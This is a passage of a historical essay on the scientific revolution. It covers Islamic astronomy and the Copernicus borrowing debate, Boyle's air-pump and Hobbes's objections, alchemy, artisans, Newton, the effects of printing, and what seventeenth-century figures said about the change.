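Ptolemy's equant broke the old rule of uniform circular motion because it made a planet's sphere turn evenly about a point other than the sphere's centre. Ragep (2022), in *Islamic Astronomy and Copernicus*, writes that Islamic astronomers eventually listed sixteen faults in Ptolemy's system, six of this kind. From the thirteenth century, several astronomers built new models to remove these faults. Historians call them the Maragha astronomers, after the observatory in north-western Iran that Nasir al-Din al-Tusi directed. The group usually includes Ibn al-Shatir, who worked a century later as timekeeper of the great mosque in Damascus.

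Tusi's most useful device, now called the Tusi couple, produces motion in a straight line from two circular motions. A small circle touches the inside of a large one with twice its radius. The large circle turns at a steady rate and carries the small one with it, while the small one turns the other way twice as fast. A point on the rim of the small circle then moves back and forth along a diameter of the large one.

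The point stays on the horizontal line because the upward and downward parts of the two circular motions always cancel. Let the small circle have radius 1 and the large one radius 2, and let the large one turn through an angle θ. The centre of the small circle is then at (cos θ, sin θ). The point on its rim has turned forward by θ with the large circle and back by 2θ with the small one, so its position relative to the small circle's centre is (cos θ, −sin θ). Adding the two positions gives (2 cos θ, 0). The point starts at 2, reaches 1 when θ is 60 degrees and 0 when θ is 90 degrees, and arrives at −2 after half a turn.

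The Tusi couple let an astronomer move a planet's epicycle nearer to the earth and farther away while every sphere turned evenly about its own centre. Ptolemy's equant had tied changes in distance to changes in speed, and Tusi could treat them separately.

Nobody connected Copernicus with Ibn al-Shatir until the 1950s, when E. S. Kennedy, a mathematics professor at the American University of Beirut, noticed some unusual planetary models while browsing in one of Ibn al-Shatir's books. He showed them to his friend Otto Neugebauer, a historian of ancient mathematics, who told him that historians had thought Copernicus invented them. Copernicus's model of the moon is the same as Ibn al-Shatir's. In *On the Revolutions*, Copernicus also used the Tusi couple, and his models for the outer planets use an arrangement found in the work of two other astronomers of Tusi's circle. Nikfahm-Khubravan and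 Ragep (2019) found that the geometry of his final model of Mercury, the most complicated of all, is virtually identical to that of Ibn al-Shatir's. The Islamic models, however, all left the earth at rest in the centre.

### Borrowed or found twice

Neugebauer and his colleague Noel Swerdlow, who wrote the standard technical study of *On the Revolutions*, thought it obvious that Copernicus had learned of the Maragha models. They thought the only open questions were when, where and in what form. Swerdlow had earlier named four points of agreement with Ibn al-Shatir in the *Commentariolus*, a short sketch of the new system that Copernicus wrote years before his book. *Where Did Copernicus Obtain the Tools to Build His Heliocentric Model?* (2017) quotes Swerdlow's judgment that these were "too remarkable a series of coincidences" for independent discovery.

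The matches between Copernicus and Ibn al-Shatir are more remarkable if there were many other solutions. If each of the four problems had ten equally good solutions and Copernicus picked among them at random, the chance that he would match Ibn al-Shatir on all four is 1 in 10,000. If each problem had only two workable solutions, the chance is 1 in 16, and it is higher still if choosing one solution more or less settled the others. Nobody knows how many solutions there were, but both men began with Ptolemy's measurements and banned uneven motion, which must have ruled out many.

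Ragep argues more from history than from probability. Islamic astronomers had complained about the equant since the eleventh century, and he knows of no European who did so before Copernicus. He argues that if Copernicus made his discoveries independently, he repeated in about thirty years what had taken dozens of astronomers several centuries. The comparison is a little unfair, since an able mathematician can quickly solve a problem that others took a long time to pose, and anyone who took Ptolemy's own principle seriously could see that the equant violated it.

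As far as anyone knows, Copernicus could not have read Tusi or Ibn al-Shatir in Latin. One possible route is a Greek manuscript of about 1300, probably by the Byzantine scholar Gregory Chioniades, which contains the Tusi couple and Tusi's model of the moon. It was in the Vatican Library when Copernicus visited Rome around 1500. Ragep traced it to one of Tusi's early Persian works because Tusi's first version differed from his later one and contained a mistake. A shared mistake is good evidence of copying, since two people are much less likely to reach the same wrong answer independently than the same right one. The manuscript is less help with Ibn al-Shatir, whose models are the closest to Copernicus's, because it was written before Ibn al-Shatir was born.

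Swerdlow thought a mistake in the *Commentariolus* showed that Copernicus was copying a model of Mercury he did not understand. In Ptolemy's theory, Mercury strays farthest from the sun when the centre of its circle is 120 degrees from a reference line, but Copernicus mentioned only the positions at 0 and 90 degrees. George Saliba, a historian of Arabic science who also argues for borrowing, thought Swerdlow's argument greatly advanced the discussion.

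Viktor Blåsjö, a historian of mathematics at Utrecht, attacked the argument in 2014. In Copernicus's model the radius of Mercury's circle is R − e cos 2α, where α is the earth's angular distance from the reference line. The radius is smallest when α is 0 degrees and largest when it is 90, so anyone describing the formula briefly would name those two positions. Copernicus was describing how the radius changes and had made no error about where Mercury appears. Blåsjö writes in *Reply to Nikfahm-Khubravan & Ragep on Copernicus* that his opponents now accept that Swerdlow misread the passage. They still think that Copernicus borrowed, and they explain the early Mercury model, which hardly works, by supposing that he had Ibn al-Shatir's version, altered it to suit another theory he was trying out, and returned to it in *On the Revolutions*. That is possible, but we would also expect someone working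 the problem out for himself to produce a poor version before a good one.

Blåsjö (2018), in *A rebuttal of recent arguments for Maragha influence on Copernicus*, disputed several smaller clues. The historian Willy Hartner had noticed that the letters in Copernicus's diagram of the Tusi couple correspond to those in Tusi's. Blåsjö replied that Copernicus lettered the points in the order they come up in his proof, as geometers had done since Euclid. In a passage he later changed, Copernicus also wrote that "some people" call this a motion along the width of a circle, which Ragep and others take as a reference to earlier users of the couple. Blåsjö thinks Copernicus meant the back-and-forth motion itself, quick in the middle and slow at the ends, which anyone who works with circles and chords will meet. The paragraph just before the remark is about that motion, so Blåsjö's reading seems better.

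Blåsjö also asks why Copernicus never mentioned these astronomers if he owed them so much. Copernicus cited Islamic authors for their observations and made a point of naming obscure Greeks who might have believed that the earth moves. For producing straight-line motion from circular motions, he cited Proclus, a Greek commentator on Euclid. Blåsjö's explanation is that Europeans thought Arabic astronomy had little to add to the Greeks, but nearly all the opinions he quotes come from seventeenth-century England, so they are poor evidence for what a student in Italy thought around 1500.

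The Tusi couple alone is weak evidence that Copernicus borrowed from Islamic astronomers. The Italian mathematician Girolamo Cardano credited it in 1570 to his pupil Lodovico Ferrari, so at least one well-informed contemporary thought a European could have invented it. *Astronomy in the Islamic World* (2026) holds that Copernicus probably reinvented it. The moon and Mercury models are harder to explain without borrowing. Blåsjö argues that the case for borrowing is weaker than most historians assumed, but he does not claim to have shown that Copernicus found these models alone. On present evidence, borrowing is somewhat more likely for the models as a group, and a Latin or Greek text describing Ibn al-Shatir's work would settle the matter.

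If Copernicus did borrow, this strongly supports the continuity thesis, though not in Duhem's form, since the ideas would have come from Damascus and Maragha rather than Paris. Copernicus would still have taken the step of putting the sun at the center, but Ragep thinks that Islamic astronomers had prepared the way even for this. Tusi had argued that no observation could prove the earth to be at rest, because the air might turn with it, and Copernicus made the same point with the same example, the daily motion of comets. In the fifteenth century Ali Qushji, who had worked at the observatory of Samarkand, declared that nothing false follows from supposing that the earth rotates. But Oresme had also argued, in Paris in 1377, that no experience could settle the question, although he then decided that the earth stood still. Tusi, Qushji and Oresme were all discussing the earth's daily rotation,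 and none of them proposed that it orbits the sun.

### The trouble with precursors

Oresme also claimed that a planet could move in a straight line through a combination of circular motions. Ragep suspects that a garbled report of Tusi's couple had reached him. Blåsjö thinks Oresme had a much simpler idea, in which one circle speeds up or slows down as needed to cancel the rise and fall that the other produces. Oresme admitted that such a planet could not keep to regular circular motion, whereas Tusi designed his couple to produce a straight line from regular circular motions. If Blåsjö is right, Oresme wrote nearly the same sentence as Tusi a century later but meant something different by it, and had not learned it from him.

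Historians who look for forerunners nearly always find some, and then find earlier ones. Aristotle had held that air keeps a thrown stone moving by pushing it. John Philoponus, a Christian philosopher in sixth-century Alexandria, argued instead that the thrower gives the stone a force, and the Persian philosopher Ibn Sina developed a similar idea in the eleventh century. In 2016 Mathieu Ossendrijver published Babylonian tablets, written between about 350 and 50 BC, on which astronomers had calculated how far Jupiter moves in sixty days as its speed falls from 12 to 9½ minutes of arc a day. They multiplied the average of the two speeds by sixty, treating the result as the area of a trapezoid. The mean speed theorem rests on the same reasoning, which the Babylonians used well over a thousand years before the calculators of Merton College, though nobody has suggested that the calculators knew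 of it.

The same habit affects how people read Galileo. *Revisiting the mathematical synthesis of the laws of Kepler and Galileo* calls his idea of inertia tantamount to Newton's first law. But a ball rolling forever on Galileo's perfectly smooth surface stays at the same distance from the centre of the earth, so on a large enough scale it moves in a circle, whereas Newton's law says that a moving body with no net force on it continues in a straight line.

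Marshall Clagett, who edited the treatise in which Oresme drew motion as a triangle, warned that historians of science are more inclined than other historians to find forerunners where there were none. They know which ideas later succeeded, and from thousands of pages they pick the few that resemble those ideas. The calculators applied their rules for uniform change to the growth of charity in the soul as readily as to speed. In the same treatise, Oresme also used the shapes of qualities to explain why some kinds of animal are natural friends and others natural enemies, a passage that historians of mechanics seldom quote.

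## Changes in practice: experiment, alchemy, craft and print

Since the 1980s many historians of science have paid less attention to what natural philosophers believed and more to what they did. They ask what equipment people used, who was present, and how readers decided whether to trust a report. Working habits can stay the same even when ideas change sharply, since someone with a new theory of matter may still use his teacher's furnace and recipes.

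The model for this work is the 1985 study of Robert Boyle's air-pump by Steven Shapin and the historian Simon Schaffer. In *Up for Air*, the introduction to a later edition, Shapin and Schaffer (2011) recall that historians were then arguing over whether ideas or outside forces, such as politics, had driven science. Shapin and Schaffer suspected that this distinction dated largely from the twentieth century, and wanted to describe what Boyle did in terms his contemporaries would have recognised.

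### Boyle's air-pump

Boyle wanted an airless space where he could place things and watch them. Otto von Guericke had already built a pump in Germany, but nobody could put apparatus inside his vessel, and two strong men needed hours to empty it. In 1658–59 the instrument maker Ralph Greatorex and, above all, Robert Hooke built Boyle a better one. *Seeing and Believing* (Shapin and Schaffer, 1985) describes a glass globe of about thirty quarts, the largest Boyle's glassmakers could manage, mounted on a brass cylinder with a leather-topped piston.

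The operator started with the piston at the top of the cylinder and the tap to the globe closed. He wound the piston down and opened the tap, and some of the air in the globe spread into the cylinder. Then he closed the tap, took out a small valve and forced the piston up, which drove that air into the room. Each stroke removed a fixed fraction of the remaining air. The cylinder held just under 100 cubic inches and the globe, if Boyle meant wine quarts, about 1,700, so a perfect stroke left 1,700/1,800, or about 94.5 percent, of the air. If nothing leaked, twelve strokes would halve the air and sixty would leave about a thirtieth.

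Boyle's air pump always leaked. He sealed the joints with plaster, poured salad oil around the piston, and recommended a paste of quicklime, cheese scrapings and water for cracks in the glass.

Boyle had built the machine mainly for one experiment. In 1644 Evangelista Torricelli had filled a glass tube with mercury and turned it upside down in a dish of mercury. The column sank to about 29 inches and left a gap at the top. Philosophers disagreed about what held the mercury up and whether the gap was empty. Boyle thought the pressure of the air held it up, so it should fall if he removed the air. He lowered the tube into the globe and pumped. The mercury fell at the first stroke and kept falling for about a quarter of an hour, but stopped an inch above the level in the dish. Boyle concluded that a little air had leaked in. If he was right, about one twenty-ninth of the air remained.

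In another trial, Boyle pressed two polished marble discs together until they stuck, hung a four-ounce weight from the lower one, and put them in the globe. He expected them to drop apart as the air thinned, but they stayed together, and he again blamed the leak. Shapin and Schaffer observe that the leak gave him a reason to keep his theory when the evidence seemed to go against it. However, a calculation supports his explanation. Ordinary air presses on a disc 2⅓ inches across with a force of about 63 pounds, so the air left in the globe, at a twenty-ninth of that pressure, would press with a little over 2 pounds. The lower marble and its weight together came to less than half a pound, so this force could easily have held them up.

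Boyle declined to say whether the glass globe of his air pump contained a true vacuum. He used "vacuum" to mean a space with almost no air in it, and held that no experiment could settle whether some finer kind of matter remained. He also refused to choose between explanations of why air is springy. He wanted philosophers to agree on what the pump did and to treat the underlying causes as matters of opinion.

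### Witnesses and readers

Boyle held that an observation became a fact only when more than one person had witnessed it. He compared experiments to murder trials, in which one witness was not enough for a conviction but two could be. He named three professors of mathematics, including the young Christopher Wren, as witnesses to the mercury experiment, and Hooke drew up rules under which those present at the Royal Society's experiments would sign the record. Some witnesses were trusted more than others. Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, remarks that Oxford professors were considered more reliable witnesses than Oxfordshire peasants.

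Boyle also hoped that others would repeat his trials, and wrote them up as letters to young gentlemen who might take up the work, but few did. The pump was very expensive, and Boyle had the advantage of being an earl's son. Shapin and Schaffer could trace at most seven pumps in the decade after its invention. Two or three of these were Boyle's own, and two of the others are uncertain. Several years after the first trials, Boyle had heard of only one or two other pumps in working order.

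Most people who accepted Boyle's results had therefore only read about them. He wrote so that readers could picture the scene and feel they had been there, which Shapin calls "virtual witnessing". His sentences are long because he packed the circumstances of a trial into them. His engravings show a particular pump, with shading, and one includes a dead mouse in the globe. He also reported his failures, which suggested that he was not hiding anything. He stated firmly what had happened but wrote "perhaps" and "it seems" when he discussed causes, and he separated the two kinds of passage with a visible gap on the page.

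### Hobbes's objections

Thomas Hobbes, the political philosopher, attacked all of this in a dialogue of August 1661. Shapin and Schaffer, in *Leviathan and the Air Pump*, take his objections more seriously than most earlier historians had. Hobbes denied that the trials were public. In December 1660 the Society had decided to limit its membership to fifty-five, not counting barons and men of higher rank, and outsiders could not simply walk in. He also asked whether all the members saw each phenomenon together. If they did not, they were relying on one another's word, as readers of travellers' tales do.

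Hobbes thought a long series of experiments was pointless, because anyone who could reason from effects to causes needed only one. To him philosophy meant knowledge of causes, so a programme that left causes open was not philosophy. Open questions also worried him for a political reason. He blamed the civil war partly on priests who taught people to believe in things not made of matter, and he thought talk of empty space made room for such things. He also argued that air is fluid enough to get past any seal, so the globe was full the whole time.

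Hobbes was right that few people could attend the experiments, and that an experimenter has to assume much about how his apparatus works. His account of Boyle's air pump was weaker, because he still needed another explanation for why the mercury sank as the operator pumped and rose when he let air back in.

Natural philosophers were doing experiments before Boyle. In 1648 Blaise Pascal arranged for his brother-in-law to carry a mercury tube up a mountain in central France, and when Riccioli checked Galileo's law of fall at Bologna, he named the fellow Jesuits who had watched. Boyle's circle did something newer by combining a machine that produced the facts, a permanent body that watched and recorded them, rules for reporting them, and a willingness to treat physical causes as no more than probable. Earlier natural philosophers had hoped for the certainty of geometry. The new combination was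 a change in kind, though at first very few people practised it.

Shapin, who later denied that there had been a scientific revolution, wrote in 1984 that Boyle's experiments were "a revolutionary moment in the career of scientific knowledge". Schuster (2020), in *Schuster and Taylor vs Shapin on the ‘Origin of Modern Science’*, objects that Shapin went on to describe modern science as originating in a break with the past, in which gentlemen defeated a pedantic, mainly scholastic natural philosophy. Boyle does look very new compared with a university Aristotelian, but less so compared with Pascal or Riccioli.

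### Alchemists

The title page of Boyle's collected works, published in 1744, shows a woman pointing at an air-pump, with her face turned away from a furnace and an alembic, the vessel alchemists used for distilling. Shapin and Schaffer point out that Boyle also used the furnace and alembic. The historians of alchemy William Newman and Lawrence Principe have since shown how much.

William Newman and Lawrence Principe argue that until about 1700 "alchemy" and "chemistry" were names for the same activity, which included making medicines, assaying metals and trying to turn lead into gold. They call all of it "chymistry" to avoid imposing a later distinction. In *Alchemy Tried in the Fire* (2002) they studied the laboratory notebooks of George Starkey, a Harvard graduate who came to London in 1650 and taught Robert Boyle much of his chemistry. Starkey planned his trials in advance, weighed what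 went in and what came out, and revised his ideas when a trial failed. He was also trying to make the philosophers' stone, a substance supposed to turn base metals into gold.

Newman traced one of Boyle's arguments for a world made of tiny particles to Daniel Sennert, a professor of medicine at Wittenberg. Sennert dissolved silver in acid until it seemed to vanish, passed the clear liquid through filter paper, and recovered the silver by adding an alkali and heating the powder that settled out. He reasoned that the silver must have survived as pieces too small to see. Sennert drew on a tradition of alchemical writing about particles that went back to the thirteenth century. Some of the best evidence for the mechanical philosophy, which explained nature by the shapes and motions of particles, therefore came from people whom its admirers later treated as its opponents.

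In *The Aspiring Adept* (1998) Principe showed that Boyle pursued the philosophers' stone for most of his life and believed he had seen a man turn base metal into gold. He kept some of his recipes in code. In 1676 he published a report about a special mercury that grew hot when mixed with gold, but did not reveal how to make it. Isaac Newton wrote to the Royal Society's secretary that he hoped Boyle would stay quiet about it. Boyle did more than anyone to promote open reporting of experiments, but he still worked in the older, secretive way when he thought the subject required it.

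This evidence weakens the idea that experimenters replaced alchemists. The air-pump trials were still mostly new, because Starkey had no comparable body of witnesses and made his most ambitious claims under a false name. Shapin adds that Boyle was willing to admit alchemists to the community of experimenters if they gave up their obscure theories and reported what they had done. Boyle kept much of their laboratory work but changed the rules for discussing it.

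### Artisans

The Austrian philosopher Edgar Zilsel argued in 1942 that experiment came from workshops. In his account, university scholars were trained to reason but despised manual work, while the better craftsmen, such as gunners, surgeons and instrument makers, tested things daily but had no theory. Around 1600, as early capitalism raised the value of technical skill, the social barrier between the two groups broke down, and people like Galileo combined scholarly reasoning with the craftsmen's practice of testing.

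Zilsel's best example was magnetism. William Gilbert, physician to Elizabeth I, published a famous book on the magnet in 1600, and Zilsel showed how much Gilbert owed to Robert Norman, a retired sailor who made compasses. In 1581 Norman had described how a balanced needle dips below the horizontal once a lodestone has magnetised it. He measured the angle at London, and he weighed pieces of metal before and after magnetising them to find out whether anything with weight had entered them.

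Rupert Hall replied in the 1950s that craftsmen had been testing things for thousands of years without producing a science of motion. He granted that they supplied problems, instruments and facts, but thought scholars had transformed science by changing how they reasoned. His objection is convincing for Copernicus and Newton, but less so for Boyle, who needed a glassblower's work for his air pump.

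Pamela Long argues in *Artisan/Practitioners and the Rise of the New Sciences* (2011) that Zilsel and Hall both drew the line between scholars and craftsmen too sharply. Between 1400 and 1600, in arsenals, mines and cities with large building projects, learned men took up practical work and skilled workers wrote books, until it was often hard to tell who belonged to which group. Galileo opens *Two New Sciences* with praise for the Venetian arsenal as a place where a philosopher can learn.

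Zilsel and Long both date the methods to before the Royal Society, but they disagree about how quickly the change happened. Zilsel describes a revolution that combined existing methods as the barrier between scholars and craftsmen fell within a generation or two. Long describes two hundred years of contact between these groups, which leaves little for a sudden change around 1600 to explain.

### Newton's alchemy and the case for the revolution

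Newton wrote about a million words on alchemy, most of which historians could not study until well into the twentieth century. Betty Jo Dobbs studied them for much of her career and concluded that they belonged with the rest of his work. On her reading, Newton feared that a world of particles in motion would leave God with nothing to do, and he looked in alchemy for the active spirit through which God shaped matter. He thought he was recovering an ancient wisdom that later generations had corrupted. McLaughlin similarly writes that Newton seems to have thought the point of doing physics was to find out God's intentions.

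In *Newton as Final Cause and First Mover* (1994), Dobbs turned this into an argument against the idea of a scientific revolution. She argued that historians had treated Newton as the goal of everything since Copernicus and the source of modern science, though he was not trying to found it. His successors kept his mathematics and left out his alchemy and theology, and historians then mistook what remained for his aim. She also thought that the word "revolution" implied sudden and complete change, and that change in this period was neither.

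Richard Westfall answered her in *The Scientific Revolution Reasserted*. In her *Preface* to the volume that printed both essays, Osler (2000) calls his an eloquent defence of the traditional way of thinking about the subject. Westfall looked at results. He argued that Europe changed from a Christian culture to a scientific one, and that these two centuries were decisive in the change. He proposed that a working scientist today can follow what people wrote after 1687, but that it takes a historian to understand what they wrote before 1543.

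The test is imperfect, because a modern physicist can follow Archimedes's work on floating bodies, from the third century BC, more easily than many pages of the *Principia*. It also cannot show that the change was fast, and neither can Ornstein's comparison of 1600 and 1700. Still, it is evidence of a deep change, and nothing in Dobbs's essay refutes that evidence.

Westfall took Newton's alchemy seriously. His standard biography of Newton gives it a great deal of space, and *Stock and Bulk in the Latest Newton Scholarship* places him, "to some extent", on the same side as Dobbs in an earlier quarrel over whether the alchemical papers mattered. The two agreed on much of what Newton had done but disagreed about whether it should change the larger story. Dobbs's evidence shows that Newton did not intend what followed, but he could still have started it, because his physics could break with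 Aristotle's whatever he hoped to learn from it about God.

Historians also agree less than they once did about how Newton's alchemy affected his physics. Dobbs and Westfall both thought that alchemical ideas about active principles had helped him accept that bodies attract one another across empty space. Newman later showed that the "Clavis", a recipe Dobbs had attributed to Newton, was a Latin version of a letter Starkey wrote to Boyle in 1651. In *Newton the Alchemist* (2018), Newman found little support in Newton's papers for the link between alchemy and gravity. He does think that Boyle's way of taking substances apart and putting them back together influenced Newton's prism experiments, which split white light into colours and recombined them. If Newman is right, alchemy contributed more to how Newton experimented than to his theory of gravity.

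### What printing changed

Historians at least agree that printing, which people now often compare with AI, involved a new machine. Johannes Gutenberg was printing with movable type at Mainz by the early 1450s. Elizabeth Eisenstein argued in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979) that historians had badly underrated the effects of the press, and that it had made the new science possible by changing how scholars worked.

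Eisenstein argued that printing had three effects. It spread books widely, so one reader could compare many authors without travelling. It made copies nearly identical, so people in different cities could discuss the same diagram on the same page. It also preserved knowledge, because a text that existed in a thousand copies was unlikely to disappear. She thought this explained why earlier revivals of learning had faded while the one that began in fifteenth-century Italy lasted.

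Astronomical tables show why it mattered that printed copies were identical. Suppose each copyist of a table of 1,000 numbers works from the previous copy and gets one number in a hundred wrong. After ten copies, about 96 numbers are wrong (1,000 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰)), and another chain of copies will have different mistakes. If a printer makes ten mistakes, all his copies contain the same ten, and he can correct them with a single list. In 1563 the sixteen-year-old Tycho Brahe watched Jupiter pass Saturn and checked the date against two sets of printed tables. The older set was wrong by about a month, and the one based on Copernicus by several days. Eisenstein emphasized that a teenager could own both sets, and that he then decided astronomy needed better observations.

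Adrian Johns objected in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that printing presses do not produce reliable copies by themselves. Printers corrected pages in the middle of a run and bound the old sheets with the new, so copies of the same edition often differed. They also pirated one another's books. Within months of Galileo's first report on the telescope, a Frankfurt printer brought out an unauthorised edition with crude woodcuts in place of Galileo's careful pictures of the moon. Johns argued that readers learned to trust print only because printers, booksellers and authors slowly built up rules and reputations, much as Boyle had to win trust for reports of his pump.

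One of his cases is the star catalogue of John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal. In 1712 Newton and Edmond Halley had Flamsteed's observations printed against his will, in a version he considered full of errors and did not regard as his own. Flamsteed eventually got hold of 300 of the 400 copies and burned most of their contents.

Eisenstein and Johns debated the matter in the *American Historical Review* in 2002. She answered that she had never claimed printed copies were perfect, only that they were far more alike than manuscripts. She added that someone studying seventeenth-century London would miss the contrast because manuscript copying had lost its central place long before. He replied that she treated uniformity as inherent in printing, while he wanted to know how people had achieved it. He also thought that the idea of a printing revolution arose later and owed much to writers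 of the late eighteenth century.

Johns has the better account of how readers came to trust books, but Eisenstein has the better argument about the size of the change. An unreliable printed table may still be a great improvement on a manuscript one, and historians would have to compare error rates in large samples of both to find out. Case studies of a single trade or laboratory rarely include such a comparison. Historians choose Boyle, Starkey and Flamsteed partly because their papers survive, and when they look closely they find old habits mixed with new ones. They would probably find a mixture in any busy workshop at any date, even during very rapid change. The mixture shows what the new practices grew out of and which old ones lasted, but historians need to repeat the same measurement at intervals in many places to learn how fast practice as a whole was changing.

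### Books before and after Gutenberg

Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden made such a measurement for books in *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (2009). To estimate how many manuscripts were made, they took the number that survive and adjusted it for estimated losses in each century. For printed books, they multiplied the number of editions by the likely number of copies in each.

| Century | Books produced in western Europe (millions) | Multiple of the previous century |
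|---|---|---|
| 11th | 0.2 | – |
| 12th | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 13th | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 14th | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 15th | 5.0 manuscripts and 12.6 printed | 6.4 |
| 16th | 217 | 12 |
| 17th | 532 | 2.4 |
| 18th | 984 | 1.8 |

Book output in western Europe was already growing quickly before Gutenberg. As universities and towns created new readers, manuscript production alone rose more than twentyfold between the eleventh century and the fifteenth, or about 0.8 percent a year. If that growth had continued, the region would have produced some 11 million books in the sixteenth century, about a twentieth of what it actually produced.

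After that, output again grew at roughly its earlier rate, about 0.8 percent a year from the sixteenth century to the eighteenth. On these figures, printing caused a jump in the number of books but no lasting change in the growth rate. The manuscript estimates are rough, because nobody knows exactly how many books fires, damp and bookbinders destroyed. But even if people had made three times as many manuscripts in every century as Buringh and van Zanden think, the sixteenth-century total would still be more than six times what the earlier trend predicts.

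The printer of *On the Revolutions* probably made 400 or 500 copies in 1543. Western Europe produced about 79 million books in the same half-century, including prayer books, schoolbooks and almanacs as well as works of natural philosophy.

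## What people at the time said about the change

Natural philosophers of the seventeenth century often wrote that they were making a new start. Unlike the name "scientific revolution", this testimony cannot be an invention of twentieth-century textbook authors. It is the main reason Steven Shapin thought he could write a book about the scientific revolution, even though he denies that there was one.

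### Shapin's argument

In the introduction to that book, Shapin denies that there was a single, coherent event that can be dated to a particular time. He also doubts that there was a single thing called science that could have undergone a revolution. In the seventeenth century "science" usually meant knowledge of necessary and universal truths. People who described plants and animals were doing natural history, which was distinct from natural philosophy. He does not think the moderns shared a method either. Some wanted to reason their way to theories, while others wanted to collect facts and leave theories for later. Shapin thinks that, whatever historians have called the essence of the revolution, some moderns criticised it or worked differently. Hobbes, for example, despised the Aristotelianism of the universities but thought Boyle's experiments were not philosophy.

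Shapin nevertheless thinks a historian can write about the scientific revolution in good faith. Many leading figures of the time vigorously claimed to be making new and important changes to knowledge of nature and to how people obtained, judged and communicated it. They called themselves moderns and attacked "ancient" ways of thinking. Our sense that something radical was going on therefore comes largely from them and the people they attacked, not just from twentieth-century historians. Shapin concludes that the seventeenth century saw deliberate, large-scale attempts to change beliefs about nature and the ways of securing them, and that a historian can tell the story of those attempts "whether or not they succeeded" and whether or not they were wholly coherent.

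Shapin's other reason is that people who live with modern science may want to know which earlier changes led to it, much as an evolutionary biologist may trace the one branch of the tree of life that leads to humans. He sees nothing wrong with this, as long as nobody mistakes it for a description of how most people thought at the time.

He is careful not to claim too much from the testimony. The moderns did not call what they were doing a revolution, and some of them meant to restore or purify old knowledge. Most people, including most educated people, did not believe what the experts believed. Women and the illiterate could hardly take part. The great majority of the world's population lived outside Europe and did not know the change was happening.

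This argument is more favourable to the idea of a revolution than Shapin's famous denial suggests. People's own words are about the best evidence of what they were trying to do, and a public, organised attempt to replace the accepted way of gaining knowledge is already a change in what people do. But their words don't show whether the attempt succeeded, just as an advertisement for a cure shows that someone is trying to cure people, or to sell them something, but not that any patients recovered.

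### What the moderns and their opponents wrote

Francis Bacon, the English lawyer and politician whom the early Royal Society treated as its guide, wrote in his *New Organon* of 1620 that it was idle to expect much from grafting new things onto old. In the standard Victorian translation he goes on, "We must begin anew from the very foundations", unless we want to revolve for ever in a circle. Bacon rejects revolution in the older sense of circular movement and seems to call for one in the modern sense, though the Latin noun translated as "begin anew", *instauratio*, can also mean a restoration. He used the same word in the title of his whole project, and he hoped that knowledge would give back to mankind the power over nature that Adam had lost at the Fall.

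Henry Power, a Yorkshire physician who worked with microscopes, was more exuberant. In *Experimental Philosophy* (1664) he imagined a flood sweeping away rotten buildings, and wrote that "all the old Rubbish must be thrown away". In 1668 Joseph Glanvill, a clergyman and Fellow of the Royal Society, published *Plus Ultra* to show how far knowledge had advanced since Aristotle. He had already predicted that people might one day buy a pair of wings as they then bought boots, and talk to each other from as far away as the Indies. Glanvill was also a leading English defender of the belief in witches, and he tried to prove their existence using the same kind of well-witnessed reports that Boyle used for the air-pump.

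So many authors claimed to be new that the claim is weak evidence of which of them were right. The medievalist Lynn Thorndike wrote an article in 1951 on how many seventeenth-century books on science and medicine advertised their newness. Kepler's *New Astronomy* and Galileo's *Two New Sciences* deserved their titles. Francesco Patrizi's *New Philosophy* of 1591 built the world out of space, light, heat and a kind of fluid, and few people other than specialists now remember it. Suppose that one new system in ten succeeded, and that all the successes and eight in ten of the failures were called new. Out of 100 systems, 10 successes and 72 failures would carry the label. A reader who trusted it would be right about 12 percent of the time, hardly better than the 10 percent he would get by picking at random.

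Opponents of the moderns are useful witnesses because they had no wish to flatter them. In 1642 the senate of the University of Utrecht condemned the philosophy of René Descartes, which one of its professors had been teaching. The senate complained that Descartes's philosophy undermined the foundations of the one universities everywhere had taught, and turned the young away from the traditional one. Descartes's critics thus agreed with his admirers that his system and Aristotle's were incompatible. But his critics also had a reason to exaggerate how new his ideas were, since "novelty" was an accusation in a seventeenth-century university.

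Other opponents instead played down the novelty. Robert Crosse, a Somerset vicar whose quarrel with Glanvill led to *Plus Ultra*, argued, according to Glanvill, that Aristotle had better opportunities for knowledge than the Royal Society because he had travelled all over Asia. Henry Stubbe, a physician at Warwick, answered Glanvill with *The Plus Ultra Reduced to a Non Plus* (1670), which he presented as a partial defence of the Aristotelians' reputation. At a major university occasion in Oxford in 1669, nine years after the Society was founded, the university's orator, Robert South, reportedly told his audience that the Fellows could admire nothing except fleas, lice and themselves.

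### Cohen's four witnesses

I. Bernard Cohen tried to turn testimony into a test. In *Revolution in Science* (1985) he called four kinds of witness for each supposed revolution:

- scientists working at the time, ideally including the person who made the change
- later documents in the same field
- historians, past and present
- scientists working in the field today

If all four call the event a revolution, Cohen accepts it as one. Lavoisier's new chemistry of the 1780s passes easily, because Lavoisier himself announced a revolution and chemists and historians have agreed ever since. Plate tectonics, the theory that the continents ride on slowly moving plates, also passes easily.

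Because the word "revolution" acquired its modern sense so late, Cohen needed another test for earlier events. He asked whether the theories, techniques and practice of the science had changed substantially. He concluded that Copernicus had not made a revolution, because astronomy changed little until Kepler and Galileo combined the idea of a moving earth with a new mechanics around 1610.

The philosopher Ian Hacking, who reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books, thought most readers would consider this extra standard the only one that matters. Nobody decides whether a country has had a revolution by collecting statements from people who say it has. His example was the "quiet revolution" in Quebec, where the birth rate fell within a generation from almost the highest in the world to almost the lowest. The name would be journalists' exaggeration unless there were enough connected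 facts of that kind to justify it.

Hacking offered a case of deep change that fails Cohen's test. Physicians had long explained illness mainly as an imbalance of fluids in the body. Around the 1790s they began to locate diseases in particular organs, and teaching hospitals and clinics developed at about the same time. Hacking chose the French anatomist Xavier Bichat to represent this change. Bichat seems not to have called it a revolution, and the word has not become common for it since, but Hacking thought Bichat had taken part in a revolution just as much as Lavoisier had.

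A discovery by Humphry Davy shows the reverse. Lavoisier believed that every acid contained oxygen. Chemists could split muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, into two gases, and he thought one of them was a compound of oxygen. In 1810 Davy showed that this gas was an element, chlorine, so an acid did not have to contain oxygen. Chemists had to rethink what an acid was, and in 1817 Harvard's new professor of chemistry spent much of his inaugural lecture praising a second revolution in the subject. By the 1980s scholars seemed reluctant to call it a revolution. Cohen's test shows that the later witnesses disagree with the earlier ones, but it does not explain why.

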